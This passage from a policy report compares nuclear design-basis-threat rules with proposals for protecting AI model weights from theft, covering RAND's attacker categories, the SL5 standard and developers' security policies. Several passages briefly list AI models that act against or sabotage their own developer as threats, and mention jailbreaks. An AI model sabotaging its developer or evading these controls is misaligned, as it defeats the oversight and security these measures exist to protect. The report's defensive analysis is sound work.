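The commissioners asked their staff in 2018 how to give credit for police help, received a method in 2020, and approved the new interpretation in June 2024. Using it would be voluntary, and each operator would have to justify its own figure.

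This arrangement is weak because nobody can compel the police to respond. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that operators cannot make police forces maintain the capabilities they have agreed to, and that it has no authority over the police either, but it was confident that they would honor their commitments. Police officers would also be exempt from the training requirements that apply to the plant's own guards.

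This confidence is reasonable for an ordinary emergency, but less so for a planned attack. The design basis threat includes diversions, and attackers who know that a plant depends on the county police could set off a bomb in the next town first. An operator would have to base its calculation on how long the police take to arrive when they are already responding to another emergency.

### The June 2026 proposal

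The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security proposal of June 2026 would go further. It would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and change the rules to let operators rely partly or solely on police or other armed forces from outside the site. Operators that relied solely on outside forces would need the Commission's approval first.

The proposal came out of a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed the Commission to revise its security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." The whole package would save an estimated $45 million to $52 million a year, almost all of it for the industry.

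Several other changes would also reduce what operators have to protect against:

- Some stores of spent fuel outside a reactor's protected area could switch to simpler rules that do not require defense against the design basis threat.
- Guards would no longer have to search for disease-causing agents, because the Commission considers that identifying them is beyond an operator's reasonable capabilities.
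- Reactor operators could adopt a new goal. At present they must prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of the spent fuel. Under the new goal they would have to prevent a release of radioactivity above a set dose.

The package also loosens requirements for exercises, computer security and staff access. Existing operators could keep their present arrangements.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the new goal would make it acceptable for terrorists to cause a worse accident than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Commission says existing reactors would comply by continuing to prevent core damage. This doesn't really answer his objection, because the new goal would no longer require them to prevent it.

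Lyman also called the police "inadequate substitutes" for trained private guards. He said police officers have other duties that could delay them and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. He noted that the Commission had recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which was set up after September 11. But he welcomed stricter protection against the theft of certain nuclear fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon. One supporter, Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, called the proposal a responsible way to handle the security of new designs.

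Relying on the police makes the most sense for a small reactor that could release little radiation, or could release it only slowly. The police have time to arrive, and a permanent guard force may cost more than it is worth. The argument is much weaker for a large older plant, yet the option would be open to current operators too. A safer rule would allow it only where the plant's design gives the police plenty of time.

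The comment period ended on July 27, 2026. The executive order gave the Commission 18 months, until about November 23, 2026, to finish its new rules, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The security rule appears to have still been a proposal in late November, though the Commission had finished others. One lets license applicants reuse data from military and Energy Department projects. The Commission called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Another, on contested license hearings, appeared on November 3, as reported in the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

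### Dividing the duties for AI

A government that adopted the nuclear method for AI developers would have to decide how much of each kind of attack the developer must handle. The table illustrates one possible division, using RAND's five attacker categories. It does not represent any government's policy.

| Attacker | Who prevents | Who detects | Who responds | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
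| OC2: professional hackers looking for easy targets | Developer | Developer | Developer shuts them out; police investigate | Developer |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Developer | Developer, with warnings from the police | Developer shuts them out; police pursue them, abroad if necessary | Developer; taxpayers fund the police |
| OC4: routine operations of leading state services | Developer, with government help in vetting staff and checking suppliers | Developer and intelligence agencies | Developer shuts them out; government identifies and penalizes the state | Developer for its own systems; taxpayers for intelligence work |
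| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | Developer and government together, without full assurance | Mainly intelligence agencies, using the developer's records | Government leads | Shared, with taxpayers paying for whatever only a state can do |

The developer appears in the prevention column in every row, even against the strongest states. This is the largest difference from the aircraft case. The air force can intercept an airliner without entering the power plant, because the airliner has to cross public airspace. A thief who copies model weights takes the decisive step inside the developer's own network or building, where the government can't stop him unless the developer lets it in. Intelligence agencies can sometimes disrupt an operation abroad, but they will not stop every one.

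Responding after an attack is also less useful for an AI developer than for a reactor operator. After an aircraft strike, the operator can still cool the fuel and prevent most of the harm. Once a foreign intelligence service has copied a set of weights, the developer can fix the vulnerability and the government can impose penalties, but neither can make the thief give up every copy. The nuclear arrangement for aircraft, in which the state prevents the attack and the operator limits the damage, therefore works badly for stolen weights.

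### When the thief is a state

A foreign state is probably the most likely thief of valuable model weights, because a stolen model is worth most to someone who has the computers to run it and no fear of arrest. Criminals might steal weights to sell them or demand a ransom, and an employee might take them to a competitor, but a baseline that stopped at OC3 would leave out the attackers with the most to gain.

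Copying section 50.13 into AI law would have this result. The exemption makes sense for nuclear plants because stopping a foreign military takes military weapons, and because a government that bombed an American reactor would expect a war. Neither reason applies to espionage. Any company may lawfully encrypt its files, lock its server rooms and limit how many people can reach the weights, and states steal from foreign companies without expecting a war.

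An exemption for states would also be hard to apply. Investigators may need months to work out who broke into a network, and sometimes they never do. A developer that had neglected its defenses could say afterwards that the thief must have been a foreign government.

Developers lack the state's legal powers and secret knowledge. They may not break into a foreign service's computers or tap its telephones, and they cannot investigate an employee as the FBI can. The Commission's 2007 test would therefore give a developer a heavier duty than section 50.13 would. The developer would have to withstand any attack that a private company can reasonably be expected to withstand by lawful means, whoever the attacker was.

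#### Making the developer defend against states

A government could require developers to defend against states as well. This seems right for routine state operations at the OC4 level, because the attackers often use the same methods as skilled criminals, with more patience, and the developer controls most of the systems they would attack.

OC5 is more difficult. A state that has made stealing one developer's weights a national priority can spend years recruiting employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. If no company can meet the requirement, the regulator must either shut the developer down or approve a security plan that nobody believes will work. A government that wants its own developers to stay ahead of foreign ones will be tempted to approve the plan.

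A duty that no operator can meet could still be useful if the government were willing to enforce it. It would mean that no one may keep a sufficiently dangerous model until someone learns how to protect it. But that is a decision about whether such models should exist, and a legislature should make it openly rather than let it follow from an official's ambitious description of an attacker.

#### Help from the government

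The government could supply what only it has instead of asking developers to do everything. It could warn them about particular operations, vet employees in sensitive jobs, check suppliers, and investigate suspected spies.

The security bounding time is a useful model for counting outside help. The operator has to write down what the outside responders will do and how long they will take, then show that the plant can hold out until they finish. An AI developer could do the same. If its plan depends on a warning from an intelligence agency, the plan should also work when the warning comes late. If it depends on government vetting, the plan should cover what happens to new employees while they wait for a decision.

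An AI developer that relies on the state has the same problem as a nuclear plant, because help may not come. The police may be busy elsewhere, and an intelligence agency may stay silent, for instance to protect a source. The AI regulator would probably have no more power over the agency than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over a county sheriff. A developer should therefore get credit only for help that the agency has promised in writing and that both have practiced.

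Developers would also have to accept some government control. An agency that monitors a developer's network can see unreleased research and perhaps customers' data. The government may also be a customer that wants early access to the models or wants to use them in ways the developer has refused. Foreign customers would have good reason to worry that the government might be reading their data.

The Commission's objection to federal guards also applies here. If government staff help run a developer's security, someone has to decide in advance who can order the servers disconnected during an attack, or the people on duty will lose time arguing. The developer may want to keep serving customers, while the agency may want to watch the intruder for a week without intervening.

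Government personnel who help an operator could themselves be spies. For reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not count police officers or National Guard members as possible insiders, because they are not the operator's employees and have no unescorted access to the protected area. That reasoning would not hold for government specialists with accounts on a developer's systems, so the baseline should treat them as possible insiders, like anyone else with access.

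Limited help from the agency, with a written list of what it may see and do, avoids the worst of these problems. Full government operation of the data centers would protect better against some attacks, but it would also give the government effective control of the company's most important asset. That may be justified for a few models, but preventing theft is not enough reason to extend it to the whole industry.

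#### Declaring the gap

A government could also publicly acknowledge that, for now, nobody can reliably protect weights against OC5. The Commission did something similar when it said publicly that operators would not have to stop an aircraft.

Openness would do little harm, because the most capable states already know roughly what they can steal. With that information, military planners could plan for the possibility that a rival obtains the model. Legislators could ask whether a developer should train a more dangerous model before improving its security, and customers could decide what to entrust to the developer.

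A declared gap could become permanent. Announcing a weakness is much easier than fixing it, and a developer may welcome an official document that excuses it from doing more. The declaration should therefore name the agency responsible for closing the gap and set a date for reviewing it. It should also have consequences. For example, the government could forbid a developer to keep weights above a certain level of danger at any site that cannot withstand OC5.

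The best arrangement is probably for developers to defend against OC4 as part of their ordinary duty, for the government to provide specific help against OC5, and for both to acknowledge the remaining risk. Developers would then have to do more against foreign states than nuclear operators do, but they also have more means to do it.

### Incentives and liability

Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, since a competitor with a copy could save the cost of training. These reasons are weaker when the thief is a state. A foreign army that uses a stolen model in secret may take no customers from the developer, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Without an outside requirement, a developer will tend to spend too little on defending against the attackers who matter most to the public.

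A design basis threat corrects this only up to the attacker it describes. Beyond that point, an operator that spends more gets no credit from the regulator and has higher costs than its competitors. Government help can make the problem worse if the developer uses it to cut its own spending, as Lyman expects reactor owners to do with help from the police.

Liability could give developers a reason to do more. If they had to compensate people harmed by a stolen model, they would have to consider harms they can now ignore. But victims might never learn that the attacker had used a stolen model, or be able to prove that the attack would have failed without it. In the worst cases, the damages could also exceed the developer's assets.

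The law would also have to specify whether a developer is liable if it has met the baseline and a state steals the weights anyway. Making compliance a complete defense would let developers plan with confidence, but they would have little reason to fix a weakness that the official description missed. They would have less reason to cooperate with the regulator if compliance gave them no legal protection. In American negligence cases, compliance with a regulation usually counts as evidence of reasonable care without deciding the case, which is a sensible starting point here.

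A developer should lose the benefit of having complied if it knew of a serious weakness and did not report it to the regulator. Its engineers will often find such weaknesses before any government analyst does, and this rule would give their managers a reason to report them.

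## Proposals to secure AI developers against specified attackers

Someone must write an adversary baseline before a court or regulator can ask whether a developer met it. Researchers and people in the industry have written detailed drafts for AI, most of which start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND published it to give developers and officials common terms for discussing how to prevent the theft of model weights.

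### RAND's five attackers

RAND sorts attackers by the people, time and money they put into one operation and by what they already have when they start. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which are shortened in the table below.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
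| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access; an insider has significant access |
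| OC4: routine operations of leading state services | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each row gives a rough upper limit. RAND treats the category names only as examples, so a private group with the resources in the fourth row would count as OC4 even if it did not work for a government. The design basis threat also depends on what attackers can do.

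The steps between the categories are uneven. An OC5 operation has ten times as many people as an OC4 operation and a hundred times the budget, so a developer that can stop OC4 may still be far from stopping OC5. RAND estimates that the leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

The budgets cover only the operation itself, so they can understate a state's resources. RAND gives the example of a web browser flaw that might cost $500,000 to buy or find. A state that already knows of such a flaw can use it again for much less.

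OC3 groups criminal gangs with employees because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. Each category includes the abilities of those below it, so a state attacker may also have an employee's help.

### From attackers to security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six from the wider security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organizations, and two specialists in insider threats.

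RAND drew on experts and a review of published cases to list 38 attack vectors, which are ways to reach the weights or get a step closer to them. It sorted them into nine groups, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering by suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that it had been used, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

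The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. The score represented the chance that a single operation could use the vector successfully against an average technology company with basic protection. It also reflected whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and risk. An attacker who tries many times has a better chance than the score indicates.

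RAND revised the scores over several rounds and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. The results are not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors.

RAND then used the scores to assign most of the defenses to security levels. It put a defense against a vector in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that vector. For example, eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer needs specific defenses against them only at SL4 or SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly so that a second defense would hold if the first failed.

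The levels are cumulative. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as requiring more than a password to log in. At SL2 the developer keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own machines. At SL3 it cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and adds a second, independent layer of security. At SL4 it isolates the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that governments worry about most. RAND also thinks its assessments may be too low, because most of the well-resourced state operations its experts knew of had never become public.

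Nearly half of the people RAND interviewed worked for companies that might have to meet the levels. Nothing in RAND's account suggests that these interviewees pushed the scores down, and they knew the systems better than anyone else. But GAO's criticism of the nuclear process suggests that a government adopting the scale should have its own analysts score the vectors before it asks the industry.

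### How the scale differs from a design basis threat

Like a design basis threat, RAND's scale starts with a description of an attacker and derives the defenses from it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chooses the attacker and requires every comparable operator to prepare for it. RAND describes five attackers, leaves the choice to others, and presents its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime."

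The scale is unofficial, and no law or regulation requires developers to follow it. It is based on expert opinion, including that of some government staff, rather than on a government threat assessment.

No one officially tests whether a developer has reached a given level, and there is much less evidence to judge by than a nuclear regulator has. RAND considers that judgment difficult and even controversial. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, that most leading developers had roughly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, that a few might have parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate, since the companies don't publish the information.

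RAND also attaches a list of defenses to each attacker, whereas the Commission describes attackers and defenses separately. The lists help security teams that don't know where to begin. RAND acknowledges that teams may follow a checklist without considering whether it suits their systems, and wants them to adapt the lists.

The 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights, not model tampering, the protection of training data and source code, or the misuse of a model by customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same five attackers to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They counted 44 attack vectors, six of them new. An engineer can give away an insight in a conversation, but not terabytes of weights, so defending insights against the same attacker requires much broader restrictions on daily work. The protection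 a developer needs therefore depends on the asset as well as the attacker, and a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that began work in March 2025, wants to turn the highest level of RAND's scale into requirements. It published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. Former government officials, data center operators and security staff from leading AI developers contributed, though the document does not necessarily represent their views.

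The specified attacker is RAND's OC5, a state operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The stated aim is protection that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation, a much weaker standard than the one for reactor operators, who must defeat their design basis threat with high assurance. The weaker wording is probably honest, but a regulator could not copy it into law without deciding how plausible success must be.

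#### What it protects

The draft covers more than RAND's 2024 report. Developers would have to protect four kinds of asset:

- the most capable models, which the draft calls covered models;
- research and software that could help a rival build similar ones;
- the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison;
- the model's outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation.

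They would have to keep these assets secret, unaltered and available for use.

Each developer would decide which of its models are covered. This is a serious weakness, because a company could commit to defending against the strongest attacker and still protect very little by designating few models. In the nuclear system, regulations, not operators, determine which facilities must defend against the design basis threat.

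The draft is written for a developer that is close to automating its own research, whose models would then be worth more for inventing better models than for serving customers. It therefore describes a network for training and internal use that has no outside connection, so a model kept there could not answer customers over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a separate SL5 design for running finished models. That design uses one-way data links, and its trade-offs are limited connectivity and fixed software.

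Inside the network, the weights stay in enclaves that run only tested and approved code. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so a thief who got past every other defense would still need a long time to copy the model. Copying one terabyte of weights at one megabit per second, for example, would take about three months. The proposal doesn't yet set the actual limit. It acknowledges that the limit could make training one model across several sites impractical, since staff would have to carry large amounts of data between the sites on encrypted drives.

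#### Links to government standards

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the requirements as additions to SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The building requirements draw on ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' directive for rooms that hold their most sensitive material. The rules for hardware suppliers come from another NIST guide, SP 800-161. Later versions will explain how the standard relates to Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information, and to CNSSI 1253, which covers national security systems.

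Reusing these rules saves developers and suppliers from learning an entirely new system. But the original rules rely on government clearances and inspectors. Under the draft, the company would instead vet its own staff, and its chief security officer or site security manager would certify the building. The draft lists both substitutions as open questions. Self-certification is harder to defend, because a security officer who refuses to certify a data center may delay a project his employer has already paid for.

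#### What the first draft leaves out

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specially designed chips, and leaves most other controls to later versions. It lists AI models that act against their developer among the threats, but contains no defenses aimed specifically at them. It says that many defenses against states should also help against such models.

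Chips show why the work started with slow measures. According to the paper, commercial suppliers of AI chips leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. A developer that must withstand OC5 therefore has to build on parts designed to withstand only weaker attackers, and persuading the supplier to change a design takes years.

A developer probably could not meet the standard in full today, however much it spent. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned, and they are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state.

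The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but its own draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, considers it likely in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that SL5 will come too late for automated research without a special effort. According to MATS, a research training program, the task force is now building mock SL5 data centers with leading developers.

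### Nevo's national sprint

Several of these measures are beyond a private company, which is the starting point for Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Sella Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, wants the White House to coordinate a program of two to three years with the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments, the National Security Agency and other bodies. It would have five parts:

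- **Software:** government specialists would help companies find flaws in their code, and the military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite unsafe code and prove that it works as intended.
- **Hardware:** the government would share technology that resists tampering, fund better chips, and trace where the parts of AI systems come from.
- **People:** federal agencies would develop background checks for staff with sensitive access and protect employees from foreign threats.
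- **Buildings:** the government would test small secure sites first and then build full data centers, which it would own and run with private partners.
- **Operations:** intelligence agencies would warn companies about threats, and government teams would stage mock attacks every quarter.

The data centers alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. The smaller test sites would run finished models but not train large new ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training.

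Nevo argues that the public money is justified because developers have weak commercial reasons to defend against states. For example, if a foreign state hides a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits may not suffer in peacetime.

The sprint takes its attacker from RAND's scale but doesn't by itself require developers to defend against that attacker. The government would create the means to reach SL5 and decide later whether to require, reward or merely permit their use. In nuclear security terms, Nevo proposes that the state build much of the defense before anyone has decided what the operator must do.

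### RAND's four ways to govern security

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) considered how a duty might work. They studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They found that such systems work less well when the institution in charge, the security requirements, the checks on compliance or the enforcement is weak. From this they developed three possible systems for AI and a voluntary alternative.

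The strictest proposal would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. A developer of high-risk, general-purpose models would register each model and assess its own security. The institute would assign the developer a risk tier, review its security plan and inspect its sites. Afterwards, the developer would submit quarterly risk reports, and the government would test its security by trying to break in. Penalties would rise from a plan for correcting faults to suspension of the developer's operations.

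Of the four approaches, only this one includes protection against foreign states in its listed requirements. Its approved plan, inspections and penalties also closely resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's system. A law that merely mentioned states would still leave open the large choice between OC4 and OC5, since both are state attackers.

In the second system, the federal government would buy AI only from developers it had authorized. Requirements would depend on how sensitive the government's data was and how much harm a failure could do. In the third, an industry body would certify developers that chose to join. Outside assessors would check compliance in both of these systems, and a developer that failed could lose its authorization or certificate. Under the voluntary alternative, companies would regulate themselves and work with the government on matters such as standards and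 intelligence.

Mitch and colleagues don't recommend any one of the four systems over the others. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI might become and how far the market can be trusted to protect it. If the concern is theft by foreign states, the first system has a clear advantage. Purchasing rules don't affect a developer that has no interest in government contracts, and a company that dislikes an industry standard can decline to adopt it.

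### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who names the attacker | How strong | What it leaves out | Who checks | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | RAND, with outside experts | OC1 to OC5 | Tampering, training data, source code, customer misuse | Nobody officially | No penalty |
| SL5 standard of Thiergart and colleagues | The task force | OC5 | For now, most faster measures and defenses specific to hostile AI | For buildings, the company's own security officer | No legal penalty |
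| Nevo's sprint | Nevo, using RAND's scale | Up to OC5 | Any immediate duty to adopt the defenses | Government attack teams | Compulsory repair of critical weaknesses |
| Government-enforced standards, from Mitch and colleagues | A regulator under a new law | Foreign states, without figures | Models below the high-risk threshold | A Commerce Department institute | Correction, penalties, suspension, publicity |
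| Authorization for federal use, from the same report | No specific attacker | Varies with the data and possible harm | Developers that don't sell to the government | Outside assessors | Loss of authorization |
| Industry certification, from the same report | No specific attacker | Depends on the industry's standard | Developers that don't join | Outside assessors and a committee | Loss of certificate, publicity |
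| Voluntary cooperation, from the same report | Each developer | Varies | Whatever a developer chooses | No common inspector | Market pressure only |

The most precise descriptions of the attacker appear in documents that are not binding, and the system with the strongest enforcement does not yet include a detailed one. A government could combine precision with enforcement by writing RAND's OC4 or OC5 into law, but it should first check RAND's figures against its own intelligence.

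Mitch and colleagues come closest to citing the nuclear method, because they studied nuclear regulation as an example. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only as a precedent for giving employers special powers to screen staff. RAND's 2024 scale and the SL5 standard resemble a design basis threat but are not modeled on one. They draw mainly on computer security and on the rules that protect government secrets.

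The agreement between these proposals is also weak evidence that the five attackers they all use are the right ones, because the proposals are largely versions of one idea developed by a small group of specialists. Nevo contributed to the 2024 scale, the sprint and the later work on algorithmic insights, and the SL5 standard takes its attacker directly from RAND.

### Cost, speed and small firms

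Security against the strongest states could cost more than any developer would willingly pay. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should help pay for measures that a single company can't justify commercially. Their ranking of what to do first draws on input from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring the company business.

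Public money is justified where the harm would fall on the public, but that does not mean taxpayers should protect a company's trade secrets for free. If the government builds secure data centers, it could charge developers for using them, at least for the part of the protection they would have needed anyway.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as the top priority. Threatening a foreign government costs less than rebuilding every data center, and only another government can do it credibly. But deterrence depends on identifying the attacker, so it is weaker against a state that expects to remain hidden.

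The second objection is that strict security would slow research. Thiergart, who wants SL5 to succeed, raised strong objections to copying government practice in her 2025 talk. She said that American security clearances take too long for the industry, and that dividing information as strictly as the government does would reduce productivity too much. She added that many technical staff are not US citizens and that engineers would refuse to move to remote data centers.

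The SL5 draft addresses part of this by applying the strictest rules only where people or programs handle the weights directly. Elsewhere in the closed network, researchers could run experiments quickly in confined environments. The strictest rules would still affect some safety research, because studying a covered model's internal workings requires access to its weights.

Nevo argues more broadly that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't oblige anyone to use them yet. The task force takes the same approach and wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This would avoid most of the burden on research for now, but it works only if developers decide early enough. According to RAND, most of the advanced groups that break into computer networks stay hidden for years. If a developer waits until a model is plainly dangerous, attackers may already be in its network.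 Developers should therefore switch before training such a model.

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict rules could keep small firms out of the market and weaken American competitiveness. Their main reply is that requirements should be proportionate to the risk a company poses and to what it is able to do. Their strictest system would apply only to high-risk models, so it would not cover most small firms.

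That reply fails for a small firm with a dangerous model. A foreign intelligence service would value the weights just as much, and might find them easier to steal. Writing the rules around a weaker attacker to suit the firm's budget would repeat the mistake of letting private guards' limits shape the threat assessment. A better rule would let the firm rent space in someone else's secure data center and forbid it to keep the model anywhere else.

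## Attackers named in company policies and the EU code

Some AI developers already publish a description of the attackers they defend against. A nuclear operator receives its design basis threat from the government, but these companies write their own descriptions and can change them.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The policy calls for stronger protection as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required the standard for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

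The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." It covered these attackers:

- politically motivated hackers;
- criminal hackers and organized cybercrime groups;
- terrorist organizations;
- corporate espionage teams;
- the company's own employees, with large exceptions;
- state programs that attack many targets at once without using new methods.

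Anthropic left out state programs that specifically target the company, for example by recruiting an insider. It also left out about ten private groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks from unreported software flaws.

In RAND's terms, the boundary runs roughly between OC3 and OC4. But RAND sorts attackers by their resources, while Anthropic also considered whom they targeted. Anthropic's commitment covered an intelligence service that attacked thousands of companies at once but not the same service when it singled out Anthropic, so the commitment did not apply when a state most wanted the weights.

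Anthropic excluded these attackers because further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This resembles the IAEA's advice to begin by ruling out attackers who could not cause unacceptable harm. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from a model that mainly helps undergraduates, but it could sell the weights, give them to an ally or lose them to another thief. A terrorist group could then get the model without attacking Anthropic, and tests of how much the model adds to the first thief's abilities don't measure that danger.

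An attacker's type has also become a less reliable guide to what they can do. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) described a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who had each used AI to attack many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. Politically motivated hackers were in scope under ASL-3, so a company that still promised to stop them would now have to stop a stronger attacker under the same policy wording. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem by describing attackers' capabilities instead of their type.

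### The exception for insiders

Anthropic's list included employees, but a footnote limited the company's promise to "basic" insiders and excluded "sophisticated" ones, along with anyone working for a foreign state. The terms described an insider's level of access rather than skill. A basic insider had no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider had permanent access or could request it for a limited time.

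An engineer who could simply ask for access therefore counted as sophisticated and fell outside the standard. It covered only employees who would have to break in much as an outsider would. The American design basis threat, by contrast, requires reactor operators to prepare for an active insider who uses his access to help the attackers.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exception, which until then had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) called the change a minor revision. Anthropic first applied the standard later in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution, taken because the company could not yet rule out that the model needed the standard.

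The timing makes it look as if Anthropic relaxed the standard in order to meet it, though it does not prove this. GAO criticized a similar appearance in the nuclear case, where officials dropped weapons from the design basis threat after the industry objected to the cost.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, it expected the danger from weapons to come from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions) was more likely to allow this than theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, it judged that those employees added little to the risk. Second, for a model that could do a researcher's work, it worried mainly that the model itself might sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

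The first reason does not account for the harm one employee could do by posting the weights on the internet. Anyone could then download the model and remove its safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix those copies as it could fix a jailbreak. The small number of employees with access makes such a leak less likely but would not reduce the harm it caused.

Excluding an attacker limits what a company promises, but the company may do more than it promises. Anthropic had planned since October 2024 to end permanent access to the weights for privileged staff and to require a colleague's approval for temporary access. It introduced two-person approval with ASL-3, along with limits on how fast data can leave its network. These measures also hinder the insiders Anthropic excluded, but the standard did not require them to be strong enough to stop such an insider.

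### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protection in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

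Anthropic explained that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused while others went ahead with weaker protection, the least careful companies would set the pace. In its announcement, it also mentioned safeguards that are hard for one company to achieve alone.

The table shows that the two sets of measures involve different attackers. It is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

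| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do | Whom it thinks leading developers should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and fairly small teams |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Well-resourced teams, probably with security near SL4 |
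| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Research new security methods; record and analyze all critical development work | Teams backed by top-tier states, probably with security near SL4, and insiders up to the chief executive |

The recommendations in the last column are more like a design basis threat than the old standard was. In them, Anthropic names strong attackers, includes its own chief executive among the possible insiders, and leaves developers to show how they would stop these attackers. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own, and its own plans no longer list which attackers are in and out of scope.

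Even the recommendation may be too weak for automated research. A model that could replace a large research team would surely be a top-priority target for several states, and SL4 is not meant to stop top-priority operations. In its list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it may become a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers." It is funding unconventional security research for that reason, but it describes its published goals as targets for measuring progress, not hard commitments.

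Anthropic also recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. It says that those who are bound need not treat each other as threats to their weights. This would save money if the regime worked, but a state can join an agreement and keep spying. Developers should relax their defenses only if inspectors could detect a theft, and detecting a theft is much harder than checking whether a country has signed.

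### Other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. A model that could help people with few resources cause mass casualties needed security at about SL2. One that greatly accelerated AI research needed SL3, and one that could automate the work of research teams needed SL4.

SL2 seems low for a model that could help kill many people. Google DeepMind justified this level by arguing that poorly resourced attackers probably couldn't steal the weights. This argument has the same weakness as Anthropic's exclusions, because a criminal gang at the OC3 level could steal the model and sell it to people who couldn't steal it themselves.

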